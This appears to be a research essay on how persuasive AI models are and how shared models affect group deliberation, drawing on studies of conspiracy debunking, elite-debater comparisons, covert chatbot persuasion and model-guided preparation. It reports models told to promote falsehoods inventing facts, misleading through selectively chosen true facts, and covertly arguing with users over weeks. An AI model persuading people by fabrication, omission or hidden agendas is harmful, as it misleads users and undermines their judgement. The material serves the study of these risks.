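The most informative result about listeners comes from instructing GPT-4o to use accurate arguments. This cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but had little effect on its power to debunk them. Part of the drop occurred because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as the standard model.

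So people were responding to the evidence they heard. When both sides had to use accurate facts, the true side usually had better ones and persuaded people more. That advantage disappeared when the model could invent facts, because people didn't notice they were invented. The advantage was fairly small, though. Debunking was ahead by about 3 points in comparable conversations where the model followed its instructions.

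A model can also mislead with accurate facts by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context that would explain them, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the unrestricted GPT-4o models raised belief in the theories by about 11 points. A listener who checked every sentence could still come away with a false belief because of what the model left out. An opponent who knows the missing context could supply it, which is one reason a disagreeing group might do better than its members would alone.

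Other findings are more encouraging. The model without safeguards moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it debunked a theory, compared with 7% when it promoted one. After people learned from the researchers that this model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims, their belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. This suggests they were still open to argument, although being told of the deception probably helped change their minds.

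In the last experiment, people also drafted social media posts about their theory and said how likely they were to share them. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that proportion rose by less than 9 percentage points, which could have been chance, although private belief rose by more than 20 points on the 100-point scale. Costello and colleagues think people are careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation.

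Mercier would expect that caution. In a meeting, a member who privately believes something a model told her may hesitate to vouch for it in front of colleagues. Her silence would keep some falsehoods out of the discussion, but her colleagues would also have no chance to correct her.

### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes models persuasive. This is the study of nearly 77,000 people that Maynard cites, though it mainly compared persuasive conversations with having no such conversation or reading a message written by a model, not with reading messages written by humans. British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, which fits Mercier's point that dialogue lets a speaker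 answer objections.

The researchers told models to use different strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 point. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

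The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive, so even if people are persuaded by facts and evidence, that is weaker support for the argumentative theory than it seems. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, and GPT-4.5 showed similar drops. In the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated would be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

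The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that more inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive once they controlled for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, although this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More likely, a model that produces many factual claims runs out of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones.

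However, a vigilant listener should discount false claims rather than just fail to reward them, and there is little sign that people did. Political opinions also can't be checked against a correct answer. If a model gives someone several sound reasons for a policy she had hardly thought about, a 10-point change of opinion may be quite reasonable.

### Fluency and the number of claims

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a statement. People tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth, so a statement in clear, familiar words can seem more believable than the same statement in awkward ones. Maynard draws on Reber and Unkelbach, who documented this effect in 2010.

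Fluency alone isn't enough to persuade people. The advice about sentient laptops was grammatical and confident, but it backfired. Fluency also seems a poor explanation for why models persuade better than skilled people, judging by the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers set models against several kinds of human persuader in text conversations about British policies. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a human or a model. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters had helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the models still beat them. Many of the debaters returned after coaching sessions in which they could practise against the model and see what it would have said in their place,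 and they lost again.

The researchers also made the models write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long as a debater would before sending them.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Persuasion compared with an unrestricted model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
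| Slowed model | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted model | 294 | under 1 | – |

The slowed models presumably wrote as smoothly as before, but they did no better than the coached debaters. They made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. People rated their arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, while ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much. Across the groups of humans and models, those that made more claims were also more persuasive.

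Thirty-seven claims are too many to check during one conversation. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and spending one minute on each claim would take more than twice that long. A person can't look up six facts, think of an objection and type it before the next six arrive. When Martin argues with Sarah about his commute, he makes one point and she answers it. If his point is weak, he has to repair it or drop it. When a model makes six points at a time, the person can refute one and still leave five unanswered.

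According to the argumentative theory, lazy arguing does little harm in a discussion because listeners object, but this works only if they can object as fast as the arguments arrive. A listener who has time for only one objection will probably pick the claim that looks weakest and leave the rest untested.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little evidence. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Only the first two are compatible with judging arguments on their merits, and the experiments can't distinguish among the three.

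The results from the slowed models don't settle the question either. Slowing the models gave people fewer claims and more time to think about each one, and either change could have made the models less persuasive. The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, because the coached debaters persuaded people as well as a slowed model that made 12 claims. Coaching raised the debaters' total by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made only four or five.

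The evidence on false claims is harder to explain away. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked as accurate ones to persuasion and to people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Psychologists usually find that opinions fade faster when people adopt them without much thought. The models' effect didn't fade faster than the humans' effect, which is some evidence that people had thought about what the models told them rather than simply being overwhelmed.

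### Eight weeks against one conversation

These experiments all had people discuss a chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a chatbot that covertly argued with people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot platform that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) came up naturally, one group's chatbot argued against their view of it. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

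The single open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert arguments moved it by 1 point, which could easily have been chance. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions showed a small effect from the covert arguments, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

In the covert group, 40% of people never came across an argument about basic income, and those who did usually saw a brief mention in a conversation about something else. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open chat. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how seldom such arguments reach people than of how carefully people judge them, and it doesn't prove that people resist a model's hidden persuasion.

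The open conversation is closer to how someone would use a model to prepare for a discussion, since they would choose the topic and read the answers. It also shows that people can be persuaded by a speaker they know is trying to persuade them. Participants rated the open chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that talked about autumn, yet many changed their minds. Maynard worries that a model's lack of any visible motive lowers people's guard, but this model was very persuasive even though its motive was obvious.

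### Labels, warnings and experience

Telling people that an argument comes from a model seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, 189 people read advice that a model had written. Those who thought it came from a philosopher with a doctorate rated the source as more reliable than those who thought it came from ChatGPT, but both groups followed the advice equally. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which a model reduced conspiracy beliefs whether or not people thought it was human. However, the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites research in which labels did make political arguments less persuasive.

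Someone who judged arguments purely on their merits would ignore a label saying who wrote them, because a sound argument is equally sound whoever wrote it. But she would need to know who was making a factual claim before she accepted it on trust.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some people before a conversation with a model that models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, those who were warned changed their views about 48% less. Also telling people which side the model would take did not significantly add to the effect. The warning didn't noticeably reduce people's general trust in AI.

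That is a large effect for a few sentences, and Maynard expected warnings to help. But every model in these experiments was used to persuade people, so we can't tell whether the warning made people better at spotting weak arguments or just harder to persuade. Being better at spotting weak arguments would help a group, but being harder to persuade could hurt it, because a group needs members who accept good arguments. Orchinik and Rand say future research should look at this.

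Seeing a chatbot give bad answers does little to make people discount its later advice. In their second experiment, Landes and colleagues gave some of their 490 participants a chatbot that answered questions with nonsense. For example, when asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated this chatbot far below a normal one. But when both chatbots then gave the same sensible advice about a dilemma, people followed both equally.

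A generous interpretation is that these people judged the advice by its content and disregarded the chatbot's past. That would be reasonable when people can assess an argument's reasons for themselves, as in a moral dilemma, but a mistake with a list of statistics, where the speaker's record is often the only evidence a listener has. Nobody in this experiment had to rely on the chatbot for facts, so we don't know whether they would have been more careful if they had.

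People with more experience of AI or more knowledge seem to be a little harder for a model to persuade. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade, as were more educated people, though to a smaller degree. This counts against Maynard's speculation that clever, educated users may be the most vulnerable. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. In the experiments with debaters, the models' lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. People who already know the facts can check a model's claims without looking them up. But these are comparisons between different kinds of people, so something other than knowledge or experience may explain the differences.

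### Has vigilance broken down?

People respond to the content of a model's arguments, as Mercier predicts. Nonsense did not persuade them, and they found invalid explanations less credible than valid ones, so models had not switched off people's vigilance. Limiting a model to accurate facts also made it less persuasive when it argued for conspiracy theories.

But Mercier's case for optimism also relies on true conclusions having better evidence behind them, and they lose that advantage if a speaker can invent evidence that listeners won't check. Human liars can do this too, but they usually have a reputation to lose and take longer to invent things. I think the experiments suggest that people are about as vigilant with a model as with a human stranger, and that they were never very good at catching false facts in the middle of a conversation. That weakness matters far more with a model because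 it can produce so many claims.

Maynard is therefore right that people accept a lot by default, but the experiments give less support to his explanation. If people were less critical of a model because of its special combination of fluency, warmth and apparent disinterest, it should have kept most of its advantage when it wrote short messages slowly. Instead, limiting it to a human pace was enough to remove its lead over the coached debaters.

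The experiments probably make people look more credulous in some ways than they are. Participants had little to lose by being wrong and couldn't ask anyone for a second opinion, and many may have assumed that a university's chatbot would be honest. But most knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than they would be with a model they use every day.

Group members can probably judge a model's logic about as well as a colleague's, but they shouldn't expect to notice when its facts are wrong. They could ask the model for its two or three strongest points instead of thirty, and check the facts in those before the discussion.

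### An experiment nobody seems to have run

None of this research tests selective laziness. Nobody seems to have repeated Trouche and colleagues' trick with arguments that people believe came from a model. Finding that labels make no difference to persuasion doesn't answer the question, because a label could make people accept fewer bad arguments and fewer good ones.

The obvious design would have people solve logic problems and explain their answers. Later they would judge valid and invalid arguments, each attributed at random to themselves, another participant or a model. The researchers would compare how often people accepted the valid and the invalid arguments, using the sensitivity measure that Basta and colleagues applied to models.

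Researchers could fix two weaknesses of the original experiment. They could rewrite every argument in the same plain style, so that fewer people would recognise their own and polished writing wouldn't reveal which arguments came from a model. They could also ask people to write some arguments for answers they reject, which would help to distinguish a preference for their own answer from a tendency to judge strangers' arguments more strictly.

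Another condition could show each argument in both a clumsy and a polished version. If polish made people accept more invalid arguments but didn't help them recognise valid ones, that would be direct evidence that fluent writing makes people less critical.

It may be most useful to compare how participants judge a stranger's model that argues against them with how they judge an assistant they asked to support their own answer. They might be strict with the first and as lenient with the second as they are with themselves. If so, models would make acceptable opponents, but people who prepared with a model would bring more untested arguments to the discussion.

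## Does disagreement survive when everyone consults the same model?

People who judge a model's arguments well can still weaken their group if they all consult the same model. Because they now miss the same things, the group may become less likely to reach the right answer even if each member becomes more likely to.

### An illustration with five people

This example uses made-up figures. Five people discuss a problem that one decisive argument would settle. Each has a 0.2 chance of finding the argument alone, and anyone who finds it convinces the rest. The group fails only if all five miss it, so its chance of success is

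1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

If all five people ask the same model instead of searching themselves, and the model finds the argument half the time, each person's chance of getting it rises from 0.2 to 0.5. But the group's chance falls to 0.5, because everyone gets the same answer.

If the members search first and consult the model afterwards, the group fails only when all five people and the model miss the right argument. Its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.8⁵ × 0.5, or about 0.84. But this assumes the group always accepts a member's right argument over a wrong one from the model. If it accepts the wrong argument in 30% of such cases, its chance of success drops to 0.74, and at about 49% it does no better than it would without the model.

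| What the five people do | Chance that one person is right before discussion | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Search without a model | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Rely on one model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Search, then consult the model | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| The same, but the model's wrong argument wins 30% of the time | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| The same, but it wins 49% of the time | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The break-even point depends on how good the group and the model are. Call the unaided group's chance *q* and the model's chance *m*. The model rescues the group when it is right and every member has missed the argument, which happens with probability m(1 − q). It can do harm when it is wrong and somebody has the argument, with probability (1 − m)q. If the wrong argument wins a share *e* of those cases, gains and losses cancel when

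e = m(1 − q) / ((1 − m)q)

A stronger group can gain less from consulting the model and lose more. Ten people with the same individual chance of 0.2 would succeed 89% of the time without the model, and consulting it would make them worse off if they accepted its wrong arguments more than about 12% of the time.

The answer also depends on how good the model is. If it found the argument 80% of the time, five people would do better by copying it (0.80) than by arguing without it (0.67), although searching first could still raise their chance to 0.93. Sharing a model therefore does the most harm on problems that the model often gets wrong, which can include problems that look easy for it. When Shao reworded the four-card puzzle, nearly three-quarters of his groups of reasoning models agreed on a wrong answer.

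The calculation makes several assumptions, and some of them flatter the model or the group:

- The five people search independently. If they share a misleading intuition, as most people do on the card task, the unaided group does worse than 0.67.
- The model's failures are unrelated to the people's. If it found only arguments that somebody in the group would have found anyway, consulting it would add nothing.
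- The model misleads the whole group or nobody. If it could mislead each person separately, one member who had found the argument might hold out after another gave way. The 0.74 would then become 0.76, and the break-even point would rise to about 60%.
- A right argument always wins when there is no model. In Massolo and Traversi's groups, a lone correct member prevailed only 27% of the time. If right arguments won half the time, whoever offered them and however many people held them, the first three figures for the group would all halve but keep their order.
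- One person finds the whole argument. Many of the online groups that solved the card task had no member who started with the answer, so people can also assemble an argument from parts. Members who had all read one model's answer might have fewer different parts to offer.

### Disagreement that lasts long enough

Philosophers of science have studied how a group can keep its members' views varied long enough to benefit from them. In work published in 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between rival theories and found that groups often did better when their members shared less. If everyone sees every result at once, a run of misleading early results can lead them all to drop the better theory before anyone has tested it properly.

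Zollman found two ways to keep both theories under consideration. The scientists can see less of one another's work, or they can start with extreme beliefs that take a lot of evidence to change. If the two are combined, the scientists stay divided and never settle on the truth. He concluded that a group needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the options and then ends.

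His historical example was stomach ulcers. Bacteria cause many ulcers, but doctors blamed acid for decades. On the usual account, a single large study in the 1950s persuaded the whole field to stop looking for bacteria. A later analysis of the medical literature suggests that researchers had already lost interest by then. The historians and philosophers who did the analysis doubt that there are many clear cases in the history of science of harm from too much sharing.

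Gabriel and O’Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, add confirmation bias to a simulation of this kind. Their simulated agents choose between two arms of a slot machine. Arm A pays out 49.9% of the time and arm B 50%. In each round, every agent picks the arm it expects to pay more, pulls it 1,000 times, and reports the results to the others. The problem is hard because B pays out only one more time than A per 1,000 pulls on average, while luck typically shifts the count by about 16.

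For each arm, an agent keeps a running count of successes, α, and failures, β, and expects the arm to pay with probability

α / (α + β)

The counts start at random values between 0 and 4, so the agents begin with different preferences and change their minds easily. Suppose an agent starts with two successes and two failures for B, then sees a report of 480 successes in 1,000 pulls. A count that low occurs by chance about one time in ten. The agent's estimate for B falls from 0.50 to 482/1,004, or 0.48. If it expects 0.49 from A, it will stop testing B. Once every agent has stopped testing B, nobody produces the results that would show B is better.

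Gabriel and O'Connor add confirmation bias by letting agents ignore other agents' results. An agent first works out how probable a result was, given its current counts. Call this λ. It then accepts the result with probability

p(accept) = λᵗ

where *t* sets the strength of the bias. At t = 0 the agent accepts everything. A result with λ = 0.1 has a 56% chance of acceptance at t = 0.25, 32% at t = 0.5 and only 10% at t = 1. Agents always accept their own results.

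They ran 1,000 simulated groups at each setting, with *t* between 0 and 0.75. The more biased the agents were, the more often their group settled on the better arm, B. An agent that already favours B keeps testing it despite unlucky reports that would otherwise make it switch to A, and over time its results persuade the others.

The bias also slowed the groups down. All the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, while a few of the most biased still had not after 30,000. A group that needs a decent answer soon may therefore be better off without the bias. Gabriel and O'Connor found in their earlier, larger study that the bias made little difference on easy problems, which most groups solved anyway.

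Strong bias is harmful because it can stop learning altogether. In another version, agents ignored every result they considered less probable than a fixed threshold. An agent that was sure of A could therefore ignore all of B's good results. Groups split into permanent camps, and when the threshold was strict, fewer agents ended up with the right belief. The stubborn agents that help a group can still change their minds, which is also one of the conditions that Mercier and Sperber set for human groups.

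### What the simulations add to the theory

These results support the claim that stubborn members can help a group, but they don't test the rest of the argumentative theory. The agents exchange data instead of arguments. They don't look for reasons, find flaws in each other's cases, or judge other agents' reasoning more strictly than their own. Each agent tests its own favourite, which is the closest they come to dividing cognitive labour.

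The benefit may also come from agents listening less, rather than from their preferring evidence for their own side. A run of 1,000 pulls has 1,001 possible results, so any exact count is unlikely. Even an agent that is certain an arm succeeds half the time gives exactly 500 successes only a 2.5% chance. At t = 0.5, it would ignore that report about 84% of the time, even though the result fits its belief. Gabriel and O'Connor recognise that the bias in their model works much like Zollman's reduced communication. They also tried a version in which agents considered only which arm a report favoured, and more bias again led to better answers, so the result doesn't depend entirely on this way of measuring surprise.

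Smaldino and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that many different arrangements help groups in the same way, by widening the range of solutions a group considers or slowing the spread of any one solution. For example, people may be slow to change their habits, misunderstand each other a little, or have few contacts. In a related simulation, groups whose members picked at random among the solutions better than their own could eventually outperform groups whose members always copied the best one.

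Confirmation bias is thus one of several sources of useful delay, and it may not be the best. A research funder can pay different teams to pursue different theories without anyone having to be stubborn. Other modellers warn against basing advice on simulations unless the result holds across many versions of the model, and they think that telling people to communicate less does not meet that standard.

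Gabriel and O'Connor's agents have no outside adviser, but a shared one could keep them all from testing one of the options. Suppose that before the first round, an adviser convinces every agent that A pays 50% of the time and B only 45%. They all pull A, which pays about as often as they expected, so none of them ever tries B. Confirmation bias cannot help this group, because no agent starts out favoring B. If the same advice came after many rounds of testing, agents with thousands of results from B would hardly change their estimates.

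The online card-task groups offer some evidence that variety also matters during a discussion. Karadzhov and colleagues counted the different solutions that members mentioned. Groups that considered more solutions improved more (a correlation of 0.28), while the number of messages was more weakly correlated with improvement (0.10).

### How alike the ideas become

The early convergence that de Jong and colleagues fear depends on models giving different people similar answers. There is good evidence that they do, even when a question has no single right answer. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver.

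Similar mistakes matter more to a group than similar metaphors. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, models that erred independently would match only a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of the excess may come from the questions rather than the models. But they also found that the larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

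People's own ideas can become more alike when they use a model. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reported in 2025 on experiments in which people brainstormed with or without ChatGPT. When the task was to invent a toy from a fan and a brick, only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people who worked without it. Each user may have been happy with a good idea and had no way of knowing that many others had much the same one.

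However, an experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found that seeing many AI-generated ideas made people's own ideas more varied as a collection, though no more creative individually. More than 800 people in over 40 countries looked at example ideas, some from earlier participants and others from an AI, and then added their own.

The results probably differ because people in the toy task could leave most of the inventing to the model. In the second experiment, people saw AI ideas alongside human ones and still had to come up with something themselves, so the AI added to the pool of ideas. The five-person example has the same contrast, between members who copy the model and members who add its answer to their own. But neither experiment asked people to argue, so the toy results don't prove that a committee would run out of objections.

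In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on everyday decisions, a model that favoured each user's own leaning still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Sarah would hear the case for Soho and Martin the case for Brooklyn, but both would also hear many of the same facts. On questions with a right answer, the chats made people more accurate, so better information can be worth some loss of disagreement. The loss becomes a problem when the shared information is wrong or leaves out something that an independent search would have found.

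People may also absorb a model's ideas without consulting it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite an estimate that AI wrote some or all of about 9% of newly published US news articles, and research suggesting that models are changing the words people use. They warn that badly designed systems could cause "epistemic drift" and erode people's own skills. In studies that compare AI users with an "unaided" group, the unaided people may already have read a good deal of AI-written text.

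### Going along with a model

The five-person example depends heavily on *e*, the chance that a wrong argument from the model beats a member's right one. Research on conformity gives some idea of what affects *e*. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) distinguishes informational conformity, in which people assume that the others are more likely to be right, from normative conformity, in which they go along to be accepted or to avoid the social consequences of standing out.

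Machines influence people less through the second route. On simple perceptual tasks, people conform less to robots and virtual characters than to other humans. But when a question is uncertain, such as which emotion a face expresses, informational conformity to robots becomes stronger. Groups mostly discuss uncertain questions, so informational conformity is the main concern.

People often give up their own answer when enough others agree on a different one. De Jong and colleagues studied this effect with agents that give reasons for their answers in an earlier experiment, *Impact of Agent-Generated Rationales on Online Social Conformity* (2025). They found that a smaller majority was enough to make people conform when one of its members was a language model.

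A model's answer may therefore count for more than a human member's. Suppose Tom has chosen the right cards, and Nadia and a third person have both chosen E and 4. Tom might hold out against two people but give in if a model gives the same answer as them. If Nadia got her answer from that model, its answer counts twice, and Tom has no way of telling that the two aren't independent.

The people who conformed may have had good reasons. A model that explains its answer may deserve more weight than a majority that doesn't, and someone who is wrong should accept a good argument. To estimate *e*, researchers would have to look separately at cases where the person was right and the majority was wrong.

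Arguments written by a model can sway people for or against an answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Rankel and colleagues collected 3,000 human judgements of how plausible the answers to common-sense questions were. On average, ratings rose when people read a model's argument for an answer and fell when they read its argument against one. Models' own ratings shifted the same way across 13,600 judgements. If everyone in a group reads the same one-sided argument, it will tend to push them all in the same direction. Asking a second model to check the argument won't necessarily help, since that model may be swayed too.

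Seeing how many others agree can add to the pressure to conform. In an experiment with 144 people, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) added AI summaries to simulated online discussions. When the summary gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, people moved further towards the majority than when they read only the comments. Prose summaries made polarised discussions seem more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less.

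Agreement between AI agents can mislead people in a similar way, since people may mistake matching answers for independent checks. In one experiment, each participant joined a conversation with two AI agents, one of which tried to persuade both the participant and the other agent. Participants' attitudes shifted more when the other agent accepted the argument. Psychologists have long found that a consistent dissenter can make people stop and think, so a single agent that disagrees might help, but copies of one model will often have no basis for disagreeing.

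### Different models, personas and prompts

One remedy is for each member to consult a different model. In the five-person example, if each model found the decisive argument half the time, independently of the others, the group would have a 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97, chance of finding it, even if no member searched for it themselves.

Real models share training data and methods, so they won't fail independently. Suppose the five models behave like a single model on some questions and independently on the rest. If they behave like a single model on 60% of questions, the group's chance of being right is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.97, or about 0.69. That is barely better than five people with no model, and if the share rises above about 63%, the group does worse than those five people. The 60% is made up and unrelated to Kim and colleagues' figure, which measures how often two models give the same answer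 when both are wrong.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that picking the most accurate model from each company is a poor way to get independence. A group might gain more from a somewhat weaker model that makes different mistakes, provided its members can recognise a good argument. Pecher's debates also suggest that using different models is not enough by itself, since groups of small but different models got worse, while groups of identical models did not improve.

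An easier option is to give one model several personas, asking it to answer as an accountant, then as a nurse, then as a tenant. In simulations of public opinion run with several models, personas made the agents' opinions more varied. But when the agents could see the history of earlier opinions, the majority view tended to reinforce itself until it dominated. Personas therefore seem more promising for collecting ideas privately than for sustaining disagreement in a discussion among agents.

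A persona also cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. If the model was never given the decisive fact, it will leave that fact out whether it is prompted to answer as an accountant or as a nurse. A new prompt can help only when the model can produce the argument but usually doesn't. Asking for the strongest case against an answer might then produce it, and Palta and colleagues' results show that one model can write persuasive reasons on both sides. This gives a group two positions to compare, though both rest on the same knowledge and the same mistakes.

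Prompts restore more independence when they contain something that only one member knows. Martin knows how often he travels to work, and Sarah knows which parts of town she avoids at night. If each tells the model this, its answers will differ for good reasons. De Jong and colleagues' advice to think before consulting may help partly because people who do so have more thoughts of their own to put in the prompt.

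### How to measure lost independence

Researchers could measure much of this without holding any discussions. They would give many people problems with demonstrable answers, chosen so that the models solve about half of them. Some people would work alone, some would all use the same model, some would use different models, and some would use one model with different personas. Everyone would submit an answer and an argument. The researchers would then form hypothetical groups by drawing five people at a time from each condition, and count how often at least one of the five had the decisive argument. This share is the coverage, *C*.

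To see how much independence a group has lost, they could compare coverage with *p*, the chance that one person has the argument:

k = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

This gives the number of independent searchers who would reach the same coverage. The five unaided people in the example score 5, and the five who copy one model score 1. If five different models behave like a single model on 60% of questions, their users score about 1.7.

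A high *k* isn't a goal in itself. People who search first and then consult one model score only about 2, because the model makes their answers overlap, but they have the argument 84% of the time, more often than the unaided group. Researchers can use coverage to judge whether a group has better material to work with, and *k* to measure how much its members duplicate one another.

Estimating *e* would then require real discussions. Researchers would select groups in which the model was wrong and at least one member had started with the right argument, and record how often the group still ended up wrong. They would compare these with matching groups that had no model, since a lone correct member often fails to persuade the others anyway, and attribute only the extra wrong answers to the model. Telling some groups that several members had used the same model would show whether people discount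 matching answers once they know the source.

Political and moral questions have no agreed answer, so researchers can't count correct ones. They could instead count the distinct reasons that members bring, but a model could inflate that count with irrelevant ones. To prevent this, judges who don't know which reasons came from a model could first discard the irrelevant ones. If groups that shared a model brought fewer of the remaining reasons, and their discussions didn't recover the missing ones, the shared model would have narrowed the debate, even if each member had argued well.

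## What happens when a model prepares people for discussion

When all members of a group take arguments from the same model, they may bring a narrower range of arguments to the discussion. A model that asks questions might prevent some of this narrowing, because the members still have to supply the answers. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested such a model in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans, who prepared for seven minutes and then discussed a policy in groups of three.

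### Seven minutes of preparation

Each participant considered one of three proposals: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. They read a short neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the proposal from 1 to 7.

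Each person then did one of three activities, which the researchers, from Google DeepMind and MIT, had assigned at random at the start. Some talked to a chatbot. Others wrote down their view and the main reason for it, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone with a different view might argue. The rest watched an unrelated video. The researchers then put people who had done the same activity into groups of three, 391 in all, and each group had a ten-minute text discussion without any AI.

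The chatbot covered the same ground as the written exercise. Its instructions limited each reply to two or three sentences and barred it from arguing for or against the policy and from praising, validating or criticising the user's position. Once a user had given a clear reason, the chatbot had to stop asking for more reasons on the same side. This rule matters because people with a firm opinion are already good at finding more reasons for it. The chatbot could ask how the policy would work in practice, invite the user to imagine an opponent's reasoning, or raise one opposing point itself. It could not raise a series of objections, which the researchers thought would make people defensive.

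One participant opposed facial recognition because it invaded people's privacy. The chatbot answered that a supporter might accept this in exchange for identifying suspects quickly, and asked how such a person would think about privacy. The participant remained strongly opposed, but told the group that the technology could help find criminals and missing people.

### Scoring the talk

Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists published in 2003 and which draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideas about fair argument. The index has seven scales, and Li's team adapted one of them for online chat.

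| Scale | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Ignores what others have said (0) | Responds to it (1) |
| Level of justification | Gives no reason (0) | Gives at least two complete justifications (3) |
| Content of justification | Appeals to one group's interests (0) | Appeals to the common good (2) |
| Respect for affected groups | Only negative remarks (0) | At least one positive remark (2) |
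| Respect for others' proposals | Only negative remarks (0) | At least one positive remark (2) |
| Respect for counterarguments | Mentions none (0) | Explicitly values one (3) |
| Building consensus | Sticks to a position (0) | Seeks common ground on the policy itself (2) |

A language model scored each relevant message on every scale and added up the scores. A group's score was the average of its messages' totals. A message that only stated a position got about 3 points, because neutral remarks earned a point on several scales. One participant scored higher by accepting that facial recognition had advantages, objecting that "live public scanning is too wide a dragnet", and suggesting searches with warrants after a crime.

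Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher on average than groups that had watched the video. The difference was 0.31 times the typical spread between groups (effect size *d* = 0.31). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the middle video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot made no difference. The chatbot groups also scored higher than the groups that had done the written exercise (*d* = 0.27), which scored about the same as the video groups.

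The gain is real but modest. Li and colleagues illustrate it with two pairs of participants whose scores differ by 1.7 and 3.6 points, many times the average difference. No single scale clearly accounts for the improvement. Chatbot users gave better justifications than people who had done the written exercise, but the study made three comparisons on each of seven scales, so one such result could be due to chance.

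A higher score also doesn't mean that a group reached a better conclusion, since a courteous group that agrees on something false could score well. The policies had no agreed right answer, so nobody could measure accuracy. The index also penalises behaviour that is useful according to the argumentative theory. A member who argues hard for one side and offers no compromise gets no points for building consensus, although she may be doing her share of the group's work.

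The treatment also overlaps somewhat with the test, because the chatbot encouraged people to think about opposing arguments and the index gives higher scores to people who mention some. But the written exercise asked about opposing arguments too and did not raise scores, so this overlap can't be the whole explanation.

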